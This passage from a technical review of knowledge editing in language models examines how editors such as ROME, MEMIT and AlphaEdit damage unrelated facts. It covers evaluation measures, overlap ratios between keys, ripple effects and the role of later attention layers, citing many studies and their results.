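This is strong evidence against the ZSRE score, but the case against the neighbourhood score depends on the model. The neighbourhood score fell by 17 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 9 in GPT-2 XL between the unedited model and the model edited with the weakest protection, so it can detect side effects when they are large enough. The argument is also slightly circular, because $\lambda$ penalises changes to a matrix's outputs, and a measure of change in the model's final output will naturally follow $\lambda$ more closely than a measure of correctness will. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the protection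 doesn't fully determine specificity.

Ground-truth-free measures can also count harmless changes as damage. If a model used to begin its answer with "The" and now begins with the name, its most likely next token has changed even though its knowledge may not have. Something like this probably happened on ZSRE. Llama 3 reproduced the reference answer exactly on 0.2% of specificity questions before editing and on about 5% after MEMIT edits with the usual $\lambda$, perhaps because the edits made it reply with only a name.

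### How recent editors score

Liu and colleagues used both kinds of measure to compare ten editors. The table shows five of them on Llama 3 8B, again with 2,000 edits. "Same top token" is the share of specificity prompts for which the edits did not change the most likely next token. PMET is related to MEMIT. WISE stores edits in a side memory and uses a router to determine when to use it.

| Editor | Edit success, CounterFact | Neighbourhood score | Same top token, CounterFact | Same top token, ZSRE |
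|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 46.0% |
| EMMET | 99.8% | 87.3% | 74.4% | 42.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 71.2% | 32.6% |
| PMET | 99.2% | 83.9% | 61.2% | 13.1% |
| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 97.7% | 53.1% |

MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit all look nearly harmless on the neighbourhood score, where they are practically tied. But each changed the model's top predicted word on about a quarter of CounterFact prompts and more than half of ZSRE prompts, according to the stricter measure. AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT on both datasets, even though it restricts the directions of its updates to protect other knowledge. These results are for a single large batch of edits, and the ranking might differ if the edits were made one after another. WISE preserved the most, mainly because most of its edits failed.

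A newer editor, JNO, does better on the same measures. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it with 200 edit requests for Llama 3 8B in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. The top token stayed the same on 83.6% of CounterFact prompts and 76.8% of ZSRE prompts, compared with 71.4% and 32.4% for AlphaEdit. Part of this advantage comes from refusing edits that JNO predicts will go badly, and without the refusals its scores were 80.5% and 67.4%. Even with them, JNO changed the top token on about one in six CounterFact prompts.

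Most papers that introduce editors still rely on the comparison between the old and new objects. *HiEdit* (2026) and *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) both define specificity this way, as do Huang and colleagues in their main CounterFact results. Exceptions include *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025), which counts an answer only if it is the model's top prediction, and *KLOD* (2026), which reports KL divergence on unrelated prompts after 3,000 successive edits.

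### Letting the model write freely

Users read a model's whole answer, but a test of the next few tokens can miss problems that come later. Meng and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2022, when 15 volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning. The volunteers found ROME's texts more consistent with the new facts but somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic scores had not shown.

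The usual evaluation of model edits relies on teacher forcing and cuts the output off at the length of the reference answer. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model a question with a short instruction, let it write until it stopped, and had another model judge the result. On questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had originally answered wrongly, six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with the roughly 96% typical of the usual evaluation.

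These figures measure whether the edit worked, not its specificity, but the reasons for the drop are also relevant to side effects. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating the name. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st", as intended, but added that it ends at noon on April 2nd. An evaluation that cuts off the output at the length of the reference answer counts both as successes.

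For ROME edits of Llama 3 8B, judged without the added instruction, success was 95.4% when the output was cut off at that length and 47.8% when the model wrote to a natural stopping point. Teacher forcing made much less difference for ROME, where replacing it with ordinary generation, but still cutting the answer short, lowered the score only from 98.5% to 96.7%. Some of the extra text may not be a side effect of the edit, since unedited models also often keep writing after an answer. The instruction helped the models stop, which narrowed the gap to 78.3% with the output cut short and 55.6% without.

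Yang and colleagues also used unrelated questions to test specificity. In Llama 3 8B, a single ROME edit scored 98.2% under the usual evaluation and 92.0% when the model wrote freely. For MEMIT the scores were 96.7% and 88.1%, and for a form of fine-tuning they were 91.7% and 61.0%. Free writing revealed more damage, but for ROME and MEMIT, specificity fell far less than edit success did. Like CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, these questions don't mention the edited subject, so they would also miss the errors that CounterFact+ detects. After 1,000 successive edits, the average specificity across editors and models was 21.3%, and ROME and MEMIT scored below 3% in every model.

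### What a sound test of side effects includes

A sound test runs the original and edited models on the same prompts. To measure harm, it should count the answers that were right before the edit and wrong afterwards. Huang and colleagues did this for facts that should survive an edit, including other facts about the same subject, and found that five editing methods made GPT-J get an average of 65% of them wrong. The test should also include a measure of change such as KL divergence, which can detect shifts that have not yet altered an answer.

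The prompts in a specificity test should include texts that never mention the edited subject, texts that mention it without the new object, and texts that state the edit in full. They should also cover tasks unrelated to the edited fact, such as arithmetic, because these may depend on the same MLP blocks.

Test designers also have to decide which answers should stay the same. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter out test questions related to the edit. If an edit changes the chemist Carl Bosch's citizenship from German to Canadian, the model might reasonably change his birthplace as well, but not his gender.

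Questions to which no edit applies are especially important for testing editors that store facts in a separate memory, because these editors must decide when to use a stored fact. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, tried every available action on 1,689 questions from three benchmarks and found none that could be answered correctly only by ignoring the memory, so a system could always use its memory without losing accuracy. When Singh removed the relevant edit from memory for half of the questions, some could be answered correctly only by ignoring the memory. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts could also test whether an editor ignores its memory when no edit applies, but Singh used only questions that asked for the edited answer.

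At least some of the tests should let the model write until it stops. Specificity scores should always appear next to edit success rates, including success on rewordings. In Yang and colleagues' test with 1,000 successive edits, an editor called GRACE, which doesn't change the model's original weights, scored 100% on unrelated questions in all three models, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

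## How an edit reaches other facts stored in the same matrix

ROME fits its edit to a single key, but the edited matrix multiplies every key that reaches it. The more similar another fact's key is to the one used for the edit, the more the output for that fact changes. Facts about the same subject have almost the same key, so the edit affects them most, but CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't test them.

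### The overlap ratio

ROME's update shifts the block's output for any key $k$ by $\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$. Writing out $\Lambda$ gives

$$\hat W k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The first factor is the change that the editor wanted in the output for the edited key. The fraction is a single number, here called the overlap ratio, and it equals 1 when $k$ is the edited key. If the ratio is 0.3 for another key, the output for that key moves 30% as far as the edited key's output. A negative ratio moves the output in the opposite direction, and only a ratio of zero leaves it unchanged.

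The first factor doesn't depend on $k$, so the edit shifts every output along the same line. If the edit makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, the outputs for other museums with positive ratios gain a scaled-down copy of the vector that produces "Rome" for the Louvre. This may be why the model's answers about similar subjects tend to shift towards the new object. Whether the model's answer changes depends on how large the copy is compared with everything else the model has computed about that museum.

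When MEMIT edits one fact in one layer, the extra 1 in its denominator shrinks the change for every key by the same factor, so the overlap ratio stays the same.

An example with two-dimensional keys shows what the covariance matrix $C$ does to the ratio. Let the edited key be $(1, 0)$. Two other facts have the keys $(0.6, 0.8)$, which is common in ordinary text, and $(0.8, -0.6)$, which is rare. If $C$ is the identity matrix, so that all directions count the same, the ratios are 0.6 for the common key and 0.8 for the rare one. To give the common key more protection, build it into $C$ with a weight of 10:

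$$C = I + 10\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4.6 & 4.8\\ 4.8 & 7.4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \frac{1}{11}\begin{pmatrix}7.4\\-4.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The factor of 1/11 cancels, and the ratios become

$$\frac{7.4\times 0.6-4.8\times 0.8}{7.4}\approx 0.08 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{7.4\times 0.8+4.8\times 0.6}{7.4}\approx 1.19 .$$

The common key is now almost safe, but the output for the rare key moves further than the output for the edited key. No other choice of $C$ would avoid this trade. The edited key is 0.6 times the common key plus 0.8 times the rare key, and the ratio is linear in $k$, so

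$$0.6\,r_{\text{common}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{rare}} = 1 .$$

Fully protecting the common key would raise the ratio for the rare key to 1.25. In a real model, too, whenever the edited key is a weighted sum of other keys, the ratios for those keys add up to 1 with the same weights, so they can't all be zero. Null-space methods, which aim for a ratio of zero on a chosen set of keys, have to let the change affect keys outside that set.

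The ratio also depends on which of the two facts the editor changes. With the same $C$, editing the rare key's fact would move the output for $(1, 0)$ 0.8 times as far as the rare key's own output, compared with a ratio of 1.19 when the fact for $(1, 0)$ is edited and the rare key's output moves as a side effect.

### Why keys overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same ratio and rewrote it as

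$$\frac{(C^{-1/2}k_*)^\top(C^{-1/2}k)}{\lVert C^{-1/2}k_*\rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying by $C^{-1/2}$, called whitening, rescales the space of keys so that the model uses every direction equally often. The ratio is zero if the two keys are perpendicular after this rescaling. If a model gave every fact its own perpendicular direction, an editor could change one fact without changing the others. Hu and colleagues argue that superposition prevents this, because models need to represent more facts than they have perpendicular directions.

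They also extended the formula to a series of edits. After $n$ edits, the output for an unedited key $k$ has moved by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(k_i, k)\,\delta_i ,$$

where $k_i$ is the key of the $i$-th edit, $\delta_i$ is the change made for it, and $r$ is the overlap ratio. For a fact that was itself edited, only the edits made after it count, so the first edits in a series suffer the most interference.

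To measure how much keys overlap, Hu and colleagues took 128 subjects from CounterFact and computed the ratio for every pair, in every layer of 11 models. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B and included Llama 3.1 8B. Some pairs overlapped in every layer of every model. The ratios peaked sharply at zero and had long tails, so most were close to zero and a few were large. On this evidence, a single edit should leave most facts about other subjects nearly unchanged and seriously disturb a few.

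Larger models seem to have less overlap. Hu and colleagues measured overlap using kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails. Higher kurtosis, indicating less overlap, tended to occur in larger models in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. Kurtosis was also higher in early layers than in later ones. Llama 2 had lower kurtosis than smaller models from the other two families, so size isn't the only influence.

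Kurtosis is a poor measure of how much keys overlap, though, because it describes only the shape of the distribution. If every ratio were ten times as large, the kurtosis would be the same. The plots are better evidence, since they show the ratios becoming more concentrated around zero in larger models. But some of this trend could occur without larger models organising their knowledge any better, because larger models have longer keys, and random directions are closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.018 with GPT-2 Small's 3,072 entries and 0.008 with GPT-J's 16,384.

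Hu and colleagues looked at some of the strongest overlaps. In the first layer of four models, the ratio for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would change Bukovsky's too. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a ratio of 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues take these cases as a sign that closely related knowledge overlaps.

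The spelling of the names is a more likely explanation. The key comes from the subject's last token, and both surnames end in "ovsky" and both product names in ".1". In GPT-J, attention and the MLP block in each layer run in parallel, so the first MLP block can read only the token at its own position. Two names with the same last token therefore have identical keys there. ROME and MEMIT usually edit higher layers, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name, so these cases probably exaggerate the risk.

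Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about overlap between subjects in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the keys of different subjects had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04, even without whitening (1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular). They conclude that the covariance matrix is redundant, because the keys it is supposed to keep apart are already almost perpendicular.

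They also argue that $C^{-1}$, which protects other facts, makes the edit less likely to carry over to new wordings. It stretches the directions that ordinary text seldom uses, so it can turn small differences between keys into large ones. Keys for the same fact had a similarity of 0.88 to 0.92 when the prompt was a statement, a question or an instruction. Yet the edit's effect on the output differed between wordings by 26.1 on average with $C$, compared with 17.4 with the identity matrix in its place. The first figure exceeds the amount of random noise (23.3) that could be added to the new value without making the model's answers wrong.

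Their method without $C$ scored 63.3% on unrelated facts, compared with 63.8% for a similar method that used it. This is weak evidence that $C$ is unnecessary. The unedited model scored 64.3%, and every editor they tested came within about a point of that, so the test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish them. An average similarity of 0.04 is also compatible with a few pairs overlapping strongly, as Hu and colleagues found. This comparison also covers only subject names, whereas $C$ covers keys from every token of ordinary text.

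Huang and colleagues found more direct evidence that overlap leads to wrong answers. Across five methods of editing GPT-J, the model got more of the facts that should have stayed the same wrong when their keys were closer to the edited key. The damage was also greater when the keys of the facts to be preserved were packed closely together. Huang and colleagues note that these are correlations, because they didn't deliberately vary the distances between keys.

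### Other facts about the same subject

Two facts about the same subject have a much higher overlap ratio than most pairs of facts about different subjects. Since the words after the subject don't affect ROME's key, "The Louvre is located in" and "The Louvre opened in" have the same key and a ratio of 1. Editing the city therefore changes the matrix's output for the opening date by exactly as much as its output for the city.

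Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, tested the consequences in models whose knowledge they controlled. They invented 200 entities and 50 relations and connected them in two artificial networks of facts. In the first network, any two entities were equally likely to be connected. In the second, a few entities had very many connections and most had few, which is closer to the structure of real knowledge. Each entity and relation had five interchangeable names, and each fact was a three-word sentence of subject, relation and object. The researchers trained GPT-2 models with 6, 12 and 24 layers on a fifth of the sentences for each network. The models learned at least 99% of all the facts, including the wordings left out of training.

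The researchers then used ROME to change individual facts in the first layer and checked two groups of other facts, those that shared only the edited fact's subject and those that shared only its relation. The table shows the share of each group for which the model still gave the original answer. It also shows the update magnitude, which is the average size of the shift the edit added to the block's output.

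| Network and model | Same subject, answers kept | Same relation, answers kept | Same subject, shift | Same relation, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 6 layers | 57.2% | 99.96% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Even, 12 layers | 39.6% | 99.8% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Even, 24 layers | 35.9% | 99.1% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Uneven, 6 layers | 47.6% | 99.9% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Uneven, 12 layers | 24.8% | 99.9% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Uneven, 24 layers | 16.5% | 99.8% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

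Almost all facts with the same relation as the edited fact survived, but at best a little over half of those with the same subject did. In the 24-layer model trained on the uneven network, the edits destroyed five out of six facts with the same subject. The shifts were also larger for facts with the same subject in all six models.

But the size of the shift can't be the whole explanation, because in the same 24-layer model, facts with the same relation received a shift about 80% as large and 99.8% of them survived. One possible reason is that ROME fits the new value to one subject. Later layers may turn the shift into the new answer only when it is added to that subject's vector.

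The relation matters as well. In every model, when facts shared the edited fact's subject, the ones that changed had relations more similar to the edited relation than the ones that stayed the same. An edit to a person's workplace might therefore be more likely to change the stored fact about where they live than the one about when they were born, even though all three facts have the same key.

Takahashi and colleagues also found that editing a subject with many connections did more damage in the uneven network, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. This nearly follows from their measure of damage, which was the loss of accuracy over all facts. If an edit mostly destroys facts about its own subject, editing a subject with more facts will lower that accuracy more. Still, it means that edits to well-known people and places carry the most risk.

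Those models were small and used one-word names, but the same asymmetry appears in models trained on ordinary text. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended CounterFact with other facts about the edited subject that the unedited model already got right. A fact counted as preserved if the edited model still gave its original object a higher probability than the edit's new object. The table gives the results for GPT-2 XL. RETS is the paper's own editor.

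| GPT-2 XL | Rewordings of the edit | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 24.1% | 78.6% | 100% |
| ROME | 96.4% | 76.0% | 41.1% |
| RETS without its subject constraint | 67.2% | 35.1% | 86.9% |
| RETS | 71.5% | 68.6% | 78.5% |

ROME lost less than 3 points on other subjects and almost 59 on other facts about the same subject. Results were similar for GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, which preserved 48.5% and 53.6% of same-subject facts. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Chinese as Lionel Messi's native language. The model then completed "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" with "Shanghai Shenhua" instead of "FC Barcelona". This test, like CounterFact's neighbourhood test, could still count such an answer as a success, so the damage may be greater than the scores suggest.

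Where the editor reads the key largely determines which other facts the edit damages. RETS makes the same kind of rank-one edit, but at the last token of the relation and in a later layer, where the key reflects the relation as well as the subject. Without an extra constraint, RETS preserved most other facts about the subject but only 35.1% of facts about other subjects with the same relation. Liu, Liu and colleagues raised the second figure to 68.6% by adding the keys of such subjects to the ones that the update protects.

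ROME's good specificity scores mainly show that its edits leave facts about other subjects intact, because CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts keep the relation and replace the subject. A model could score almost as high after an edit as before and still have lost most of what it knew about the edited subject.

Shared keys also make edits interfere with one another. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) used MEMIT to make pairs of edits in GPT-J. When both edits were about the same subject, the cosine similarity of their keys was close to 1, and the first edit worked much less often than when the subjects differed. In longer series of edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the first edit also did much worse if the last one was about the same subject.

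Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, made the comparison cleaner by changing only the subjects of a set of facts and keeping the relations and objects the same. When MEMIT wrote 100 facts into GPT-J, its success rate was 100% if each fact had a different subject, but 27% if the subject was always "John Smith". Ten facts about one subject were enough to bring the rate below 50%. Success also declined gradually as the keys in a batch got closer together, as expected if overlap is the cause. Simple fine-tuning, which does not store facts as pairs of keys and values, did no worse with one subject than with many.

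Dong and colleagues then searched for a single value vector that would produce all the new facts about a subject at once. This roughly doubled the success rate in GPT-J, to 51%. One vector can thus carry several facts about a subject if the editor accounts for all of them. A normal ROME edit accounts for only one, which helps explain why it damages the others.

### When other facts should change

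Some of the facts that an edit reaches should change. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call the further changes that a new fact implies "ripple effects". If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also name Prince as the brother's sibling, and it should include the brother when asked for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still give the same answer when asked who Prince's mother is.

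Cohen and colleagues tested these expectations with a benchmark called RippleEdits. They used only edits that had succeeded and questions that depended on facts the model knew before the edit, so that wrong answers would reflect the editing rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. Averaged over three sets of edits, GPT-2 XL edited with ROME correctly answered only 26.5% of questions about logical consequences, about 38% of questions that combined the new fact with another one, and 37.6% of questions about facts on the same subject that should have stayed the same. MEMIT's scores were within 3 points of ROME's on all four tests.

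An edit can therefore miss facts that should change and alter facts that should not, because the overlap ratio depends on the directions of the facts' keys, not on how the facts are logically related. If an edit gives Prince a new brother, the model should also list Prince as that brother's sibling. But the brother's key may be almost perpendicular to Prince's, so the edit hardly affects that fact. The fact of who Prince's mother is should stay the same, but it shares Prince's key, so the edit affects it in full. An edit to "Prince" did carry over, as it should, to other names for him, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", at least 86.8% of the time in every test, probably because the model gives both names similar keys by the time they reach the edited layer.

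Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in GPT-2 XL. The model kept its original answer in 27% of them, gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 42%, and gave a non-answer such as "unknown" in 31%. Most failures were therefore new errors rather than old answers that the edit had left unchanged.

The models could answer many of these questions when the new fact was in the prompt instead of edited into their weights. Cohen and colleagues left the weights alone and stated the new fact before the question, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". For edits about popular subjects in the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, this raised the score on logical consequences from 22.0% with ROME to 57.2%, and on facts that should stay the same from 20.6% to 78.0%. Most of the failures therefore can't be explained by an inability to draw the right conclusions.

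Newer editing methods have the same problem. Huang and colleagues tested five methods on GPT-J. On average, these updated only 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and corrupted about 65% of those that should have stayed the same. GLAME, which uses a graph of related facts to help an edit spread, did best on both measures but still corrupted 54.5%. AlphaEdit updated more facts than ROME (66.8% against 60.5%) but also corrupted more (71.2% against 65.9%).

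Facts that should change after an edit did so most often when their keys were moderately close to the edited key. When the keys were very close and the facts needed different new answers, the success rate could fall. This is the John Smith problem again, since nearly identical keys can't easily lead to different values.

### Predicting which facts will move

An editor who knew in advance which facts were at risk could check them or protect them. The overlap ratio is a natural predictor, but it covers only one matrix and ignores what later layers do with the change. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, proposed a measure that takes in the whole model. For two facts $x$ and $y$, with questions $q$ and answers $a$, it is the cosine similarity of two gradients:

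$$\mathrm{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P(a_y\mid q_y)\big).$$

The gradient for a fact measures how much each weight in the model affects the probability of that fact's answer. If an editor takes a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient for fact $x$, the probability of fact $y$'s answer changes by about $\eta$ times the dot product of the two facts' gradients. If two facts have similar gradients, the probabilities of their answers should therefore rise and fall together.

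For a single matrix $W$, there is a direct link to overlapping keys. Suppose each answer depends on $W$ through one token, with key $k$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to the block's output. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $g k^\top$, and the similarity of two such gradients is

$$\cos(g_x, g_y)\,\cos(k_x, k_y).$$

The first factor measures whether the two answers respond to the same change in the output. The second measures the overlap between the keys, without whitening. Two facts about the Louvre can have the same key and still have low gradient similarity if their answers depend on different parts of the value.

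Qin and colleagues tested gradient similarity with ROME and MEMIT in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. On questions whose answers should change, higher similarity correlated with better updates, with a correlation of up to 0.85. Gradient similarity also helps explain some failures. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its negation had very similar gradients, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" for both. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model might also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and "Syria" had the higher gradient similarity of the two. In a bilingual model, the same fact in English and Chinese had a similarity near zero, and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

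However, gradient similarity predicted damage poorly. On the two parts of RippleEdits where answers should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in probability. They regard this as confirmation that the measure is specific to facts that should change, but it is a serious gap for an editor worried about side effects. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a related measure, which was associated with successful updates for most methods but only weakly with corrupted facts.

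Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, had more success with a simpler predictor. For each pair of facts, they took the residual stream at the last token of each subject, in the highest layer where the model is thought to recall facts, and computed the cosine similarity of the two vectors. They tested this on 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one, drawn from 11,427 facts in many fields, with five editing methods and three models. They measured how far the scores for the next token moved after the edit and how much the log-probability of the original answer changed. Their predictor had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with these changes, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity, and was 2.7 times as fast to compute.

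These correlations are probably higher than an editor would see in practice. Baser and colleagues chose pairs with a wide range of effects, which makes a correlation stronger. In a random sample, most pairs would have similarly small effects. Part of the correlation may also come from facts with the same subject, which have similar vectors at the subject token and which an editor could find by name. It is harder to find the few facts about other subjects that an edit will disturb, and a list of related topics may not contain them. Baser and colleagues illustrate this with an edit to a political fact that changes the model's answer about music.

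## How later layers spread the edited signal

An edit can change an answer about another subject even if the keys of the two subjects don't overlap. When a text mentions the edited subject, the edited matrix adds its new output to the residual stream at that word. Attention in any later layer can then carry that output to other positions, which may have happened in the Obama example.

The model uses the same route when it recalls facts normally. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Its results broadly support Meng and colleagues' account of recall. It also found that information about the relation reaches the final position first, and attention heads in higher layers then use it to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector. Blocking the final position from attending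 to the subject in a few middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. ROME changes an MLP block early on this route, so it depends on the later heads to carry the new answer to the final position.

### How an edited vector attracts attention

An attention head at the final position $n$ gives each position $j$ a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out rescaling steps again, the score, the weight and the head's output are

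$$s_j = \frac{(W_Q h_n)^\top (W_K h_j)}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j\, W_{OV}\, h_j .$$

Here $h_j$ is the residual stream vector at position $j$, $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared, and the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_{OV}$ belong to the head. If an edit adds a vector $\delta$ at the subject, it changes what the head copies from there. It also changes the score for that position by

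$$\frac{(W_Q h_n)^\top W_K\,\delta}{\sqrt d}.$$

Attention weights depend exponentially on the scores, so a moderate change in a score can have a large effect. Suppose ten tokens have equal scores, so each gets 10% of the head's attention. If the edit raises the subject token's score by 3, that token gets 69% and the others get about 3% each. The head then copies much more from the edited subject and much less from the rest of the text.

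ROME's search for the new value tends to produce vectors that draw more attention to the edited subject. The gradient passes through the attention scores as well as the copied content, so the search can make "Rome" more likely by increasing attention to "Louvre". Only the objective's penalty on "The Louvre is a" discourages the same heads from attending to "Louvre" when the text is about something else.

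The search also gives the new answer a much higher probability than the model gives ordinary facts. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 XL gave facts from its training an average probability of 0.39, compared with 0.98 for facts written by EMMET, the batch version of ROME.

### Excess attention to the edited subject

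Wang and colleagues tested prompts that mention the edited subject but ask about a different relation, such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is" after an edit to the tower's location. Before editing, GPT-J gave the right answer a higher probability than the edit's new object on 79.7% of these prompts. After ROME edits, this fell to 11.9%, and the average probability was 48.4% for the new object and 3.3% for the right answer. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) reports a similar effect on questions that require an extra step of reasoning from the edited fact. On these questions, ROME edits raised the average probability of the new object from 0.27% to 41.03%, although it wasn't a plausible answer.

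To find where the error enters, Wang and colleagues ran the edited GPT-J on prompts that begin by stating the edit, and copied some of its internal outputs into the original model. The edit had lowered the probability of the right answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying the MLP outputs from six layers near the edit reproduced up to 4.59 points of this drop, and copying attention outputs from six middle-to-upper layers reproduced up to 3.74 points. These figures add up to more than the total drop because they measure successive stages of the same route.

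The researchers also compared each head's attention weights before and after the edit. Larger changes correlated with a higher probability of the new object, at 0.49 on prompts that begin with the edit statement and 0.62 on prompts about another relation. The length of the edited vector was a much poorer predictor, with correlations of 0.01 and 0.31. Whether the signal causes these errors therefore depends on its direction as well as its strength, because a head's score rises only if $W_K\delta$ points along $W_Q h_n$.

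To test attention's causal role, Wang and colleagues patched the original model's attention weights into ten neighbouring layers of the edited model. This left the edited vector in place but returned the attention paid to it in those layers to normal. The probability of the new object fell by 54% on one kind of prompt and 90% on the other. Restoring only the attention score between the final position and the subject's last token had nearly the same effect.

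They then added a penalty on excess attention to ROME's search. It applies to a head only if the head attends to the subject more strongly than any head in that layer did before the edit. If $H_\ell$ is the set of such heads in layer $\ell$, the penalty for one prompt is

$$\gamma \sum_\ell \sum_{h\in H_\ell} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(A_{\ell,h}\,\Vert\,A^{z}_{\ell,h}\big),$$

where $A_{\ell,h}$ and $A^{z}_{\ell,h}$ are the head's attention weights at the final position without and with the trial value $z$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The table shows how often the model preferred the new object on rewordings and the right object on the other three kinds of prompt.

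| Model and edit | Rewordings | Other subjects | Other subjects, after the edit statement | Same subject, another relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 17.7% | 82.4% | 62.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.6% | 80.3% | 30.4% | 11.9% |
| GPT-J, ROME with penalty | 96.4% | 80.9% | 49.4% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, unedited | 9.5% | 87.2% | 64.3% | 92.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, ROME | 99.5% | 82.2% | 52.2% | 29.4% |
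| Llama 3 8B, ROME with penalty | 96.9% | 83.2% | 58.5% | 47.7% |

In GPT-J, the penalty undid more than half of the damage when the prompt began with the edit statement, but only about a quarter when the prompt asked about another relation. The penalty also weakened the edit more than the scores for rewordings indicate, as the average probability GPT-J gave the new object on rewordings fell from 76.9% to 53.7%.

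Excess attention can also disrupt tasks unrelated to the edited fact. Wang and colleagues placed the edit statement before multiple-choice questions about everyday physical reasoning. GPT-NeoX-20B's accuracy on them was 76.5% before editing, 72.8% after ROME edits and 64.7% after PMET edits. The penalty raised accuracy after PMET edits to 71.6%. In most of the other models, accuracy hardly changed.

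### Which later components carry the new answer

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured how much each attention and MLP output adds to an answer in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. For a component with output $c$ and a word $y$, the contribution is

$$\log p(y\mid h+c) - \log p(y\mid h),$$

where the model's final step converts the residual stream, with and without $c$, into probabilities. They computed this before and after editing, for about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

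In successful edits, most of the increase in the new answer's score came from attention in the middle and later layers. MLP blocks added little in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in Llama 2. In the middle layers, attention and MLP blocks together lowered the old answer's score. These measurements cover only direct contributions at the end of the prompt. They exclude any effect a component has by changing the input to a later one, including the effect of the edited MLP block's output at the subject.

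The pattern was similar for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights. These models therefore rely heavily on later attention even when no weights are edited, perhaps because that is how they move information from an earlier position to the end of a prompt.

Cao and colleagues also changed answers by steering these components directly, without editing any weights. In GPT-2 XL, adjusting the attention outputs of layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer for 98% of 120 facts. Adjusting the MLP outputs of the same layers did so for only 3%. Changing attention outputs in later layers can therefore be enough to change an answer, although this doesn't establish that ROME depends on abnormal attention.

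### One mask that reverses many edits

Self-repair suggests that a model can reach a fact by several routes, so Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) asked in *One Mask to Rule Them All* how changing one layer can override all of them. They argue that different edits use the same weights to create a signal to which later attention gives too much weight, and that this suppresses the old fact without erasing it.

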